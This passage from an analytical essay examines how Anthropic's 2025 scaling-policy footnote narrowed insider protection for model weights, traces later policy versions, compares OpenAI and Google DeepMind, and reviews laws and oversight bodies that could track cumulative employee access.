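Greenblatt suspected from the timing that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard when it was needed. He had no direct evidence, and he listed innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. He also credited the company for publishing the change and its reasons, and thought other developers' security commitments were worse.

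In a later discussion, a critic asked whether the exclusion also covered people at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. An Anthropic employee answered that, as he understood it, the standard still applied to people there who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He added that a theft by someone the standard excluded would still be a security incident. The critic accepted that authorised use of the weights is different from permission to move them to another machine, but the number of excluded people remained unknown.

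Neither of Anthropic's stated reasons addresses the danger that a few insiders could keep a model's abilities for themselves. This is understandable, because Anthropic set ASL-3 security in its policy to match weapons risks and early research automation. But a reader who saw only the words "minor revision" could not tell that the excluded employees are those most able to take part in such a scheme.

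The case only partly fits each side's account. The edit was small and had a reassuring label, like the changes at the invented company, but it was also an open decision by the company's leaders. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them.

### Promised protection and actual permissions

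The footnote gave nobody access, so an effective-permission diff of Anthropic's systems before and after 14 May would have shown no effect from it. The company was introducing stronger controls at about the same time, and actual access may well have become tighter while the promise became weaker. Version 2.2 therefore does not prove that more people could reach the weights.

The promise still matters because auditors and critics measure Anthropic against it. Under the old footnote, an outsider could have asked the company for evidence that an engineer with access would fail to steal the weights. Anthropic could now reply that the standard, with its new footnote, doesn't require this.

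The new definition also ties the promise to the permissions in an odd way. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees adopts the same footnote, and 100 of them can request access to systems that process weights. Its security must stop the other 900. The company then makes a forty-person evaluations team eligible:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who can request access | 100 | 140 |
| Employees whom the standard must stop | 900 | 860 |

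Forty more people can get access to the weights, which has made the standard easier to meet. If the promise were to withstand all employees, each new grant would have made the standard harder to meet, because the developer would have to stop one more person with access. Under the new footnote, many small grants could reduce the number of employees the promise covers without anyone editing the policy. Making access expire would not prevent this, since eligible people count as sophisticated insiders even while they have no access.

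A company could repair the definition by limiting the exclusion to, say, 50 named employees and requiring the board's approval to exclude more. A series of grants would then eventually reach the board.

### Insider security in later versions

Nine months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole structure. It separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that it could not commit unilaterally to everything it recommended, because if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

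Anthropic's strongest statement about insiders is a recommendation for when AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. At that point, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use its models to do catastrophic harm. This would probably take controls or monitoring that bind every employee "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is much closer to what Forethought wants than anything in version 2.2, but Anthropic does not commit to following it.

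Anthropic comes closer to making a promise in two situations. First, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay its work if necessary, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. Second, if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen.

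Anthropic's plan includes keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees. This could catch an insider who misuses model weights but, like other programs that look for odd behaviour, it might miss a slow build-up of approved permissions.

| Version | In effect from | Change to insider security |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | None; only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders explicitly excluded |
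| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes everyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights, and all state-compromised insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Plan to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections; protection against insiders up to the chief executive becomes an industry-wide recommendation |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | None |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | None directly, but an outside trust gains powers over external review |
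| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | None listed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | None listed |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has the same recommendation about insiders as version 3.0. Anthropic mainly clarified when it would consider AI research automated, and stated that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

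The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is Version 3.4 (2026). Its *Risk Report* (2026), published the following month, grouped the policy's recent changes under five headings: research automation, weapons, the dates that reports cover, redactions, and the governance and review of reports. None of them is about insiders or access to model weights.

Read together, the table's entries show that Anthropic has not restored the coverage of insiders that version 2.2 removed. Version 3.0 has no matching footnote, but under it Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which it introduced under version 2.2. The narrower standard therefore appears to have become the starting point for later promises.

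Anthropic's regular reporting has a similar moving baseline. The company promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to include noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous one. A steady rise in the number of people eligible to access the weights might therefore never seem noteworthy, unless Anthropic also compared the current number with the number on a fixed date, such as May 2025.

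Anthropic already does something like this for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified", with their original wording and target dates. Anyone can compare a finished goal with its original version, although the company decides which modifications are meaningful.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described a similar access system in 2024. More than one person had to approve access to sensitive resources, including model weights, and access could expire unless somebody renewed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that met an employee's need, but people still approved the request. This should make it less common to give employees broad roles because nobody can find the right narrow one.

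The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, requires stronger security for models with high capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements, with public notice, if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. Both companies could therefore lower a standard openly in a single decision.

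Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, came closest to describing the problem of people who can act alone. At one of its higher security levels, staff outside the core research team would no longer be able to access the raw weights unilaterally, with exceptions for business need. The exceptions could have mattered as much as the rule, because nearly every request inside a company serves some business need.

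In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its own list with references to RAND's security levels. This gives outsiders a more detailed standard, which includes limits at level three on how many people may copy or handle weights. But Google DeepMind called for security broadly in line with those levels, which doesn't commit it to every measure. It also hasn't published how many people have access.

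The differences in wording between the three companies' policies are little help in judging which company is safer, because a policy's level of detail doesn't determine how strict the company's controls are or how many exceptions it makes. Anthropic's footnote caused a dispute partly because it was specific enough for outsiders to see what had changed.

### What the law makes visible

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

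SB 53 does not define "material", and no regulator or auditor decides in advance what counts, so the developer makes the first judgement, as makers of medical devices do about their own changes. A company that considers an edit to a footnote minor might conclude that it need not publish it. The attorney general could disagree, but only after learning of the edit. Anthropic promises to publish every change to its scaling policy, which is more than the law requires.

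Companies can also have more than one framework. Anthropic said in version 3.0 that it handles legal requirements such as those of SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The legal duty to explain changes would apply to those documents, while the better-known scaling policy remains voluntary. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length, listing costly steps the company has taken for safety and disputing parts of Calvin's wider criticism.

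A more basic limit is that these laws reveal changes in written promises, but not changes in permissions. If a framework commits the company to two-party control, the company can double the number of eligible people without changing the framework. SB 53 does require the framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by people inside the company. But at the invented company, someone had approved every permission that let Ana make a copy alone. A transfer under those permissions might not count as unauthorised unless a separate rule limited what she could use the copy for.

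The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives officials more to review. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. They give the AI Office their full framework and record how and why they change it, though the public may get only a summary. They must also limit access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, and audit that access regularly.

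Illinois will add audits from 2028, but their usefulness for this problem will depend on what auditors test. Auditors would pass the invented company if they checked whether every grant had a proper approval, but would quickly find the problem if they asked for the smallest sufficient group today and a year earlier. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its scaling policy about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results are good.

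### Who could act on the numbers

No major developer appears to publish cumulative access figures, such as the number of people eligible to access the weights now and at a fixed earlier date. None appears to publish its smallest sufficient group either. Anthropic has disclosed that 5.2 percent of its employees work in security or related roles, which indicates effort but does not show how access is spread.

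Developers have a reasonable excuse for not disclosing some of this. If a company announced that one person can copy the weights, thieves would know to look for that person. But it could publish less sensitive facts, such as whether the number of people eligible for access has risen or fallen since its first report and how old its oldest exception is. It could give the exact figures to a few outsiders who could act on them.

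Several such people already exist at or around Anthropic:

| Who | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Proposed policy changes and Risk Reports | Refuse a policy change |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same, plus regular briefings | Request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers |
| External reviewers | A nearly complete Risk Report | Publish their criticism |
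| Employees | Unredacted Risk Reports | Report a breach of the policy |
| California's attorney general | Published frameworks | Take the company to court |
| EU AI Office | The full framework and its changes | Demand information and seek fines |

The board includes the chief executive, so it is only partly outside management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, is further from management. Version 3.2 of the policy let the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and formally required the company to brief it regularly. The Trust must be consulted on changes to the policy, but the board decides whether to make them.

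External reviewers may be the most promising readers of access figures. Under version 3.0, a reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their findings. But Anthropic only has to use them when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information; otherwise, someone has to ask for a review.

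Employees are the most likely to notice a dangerous combination of changes, because they know who works with whom. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. But an employee who worked out that Ana could copy the weights by herself would have no broken rule to cite. A written rule that copying the weights must take at least two or three people would give that employee a breach to report. If the rule were part of the legal framework, the attorney general could also enforce it.

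None of these people appears to receive the one figure that would show gradual concentration. A developer could send the same one-page report every quarter to its board, an outside reviewer and a body like the Trust. It would give the size of the smallest sufficient group, the number of eligible people and the age of the oldest exception, each beside its value on a fixed date. The report would also help against open orders. An executive's demand for exclusive access would change the figures, and if she ordered her staff to stop producing the report, all three recipients would notice that it had not arrived.
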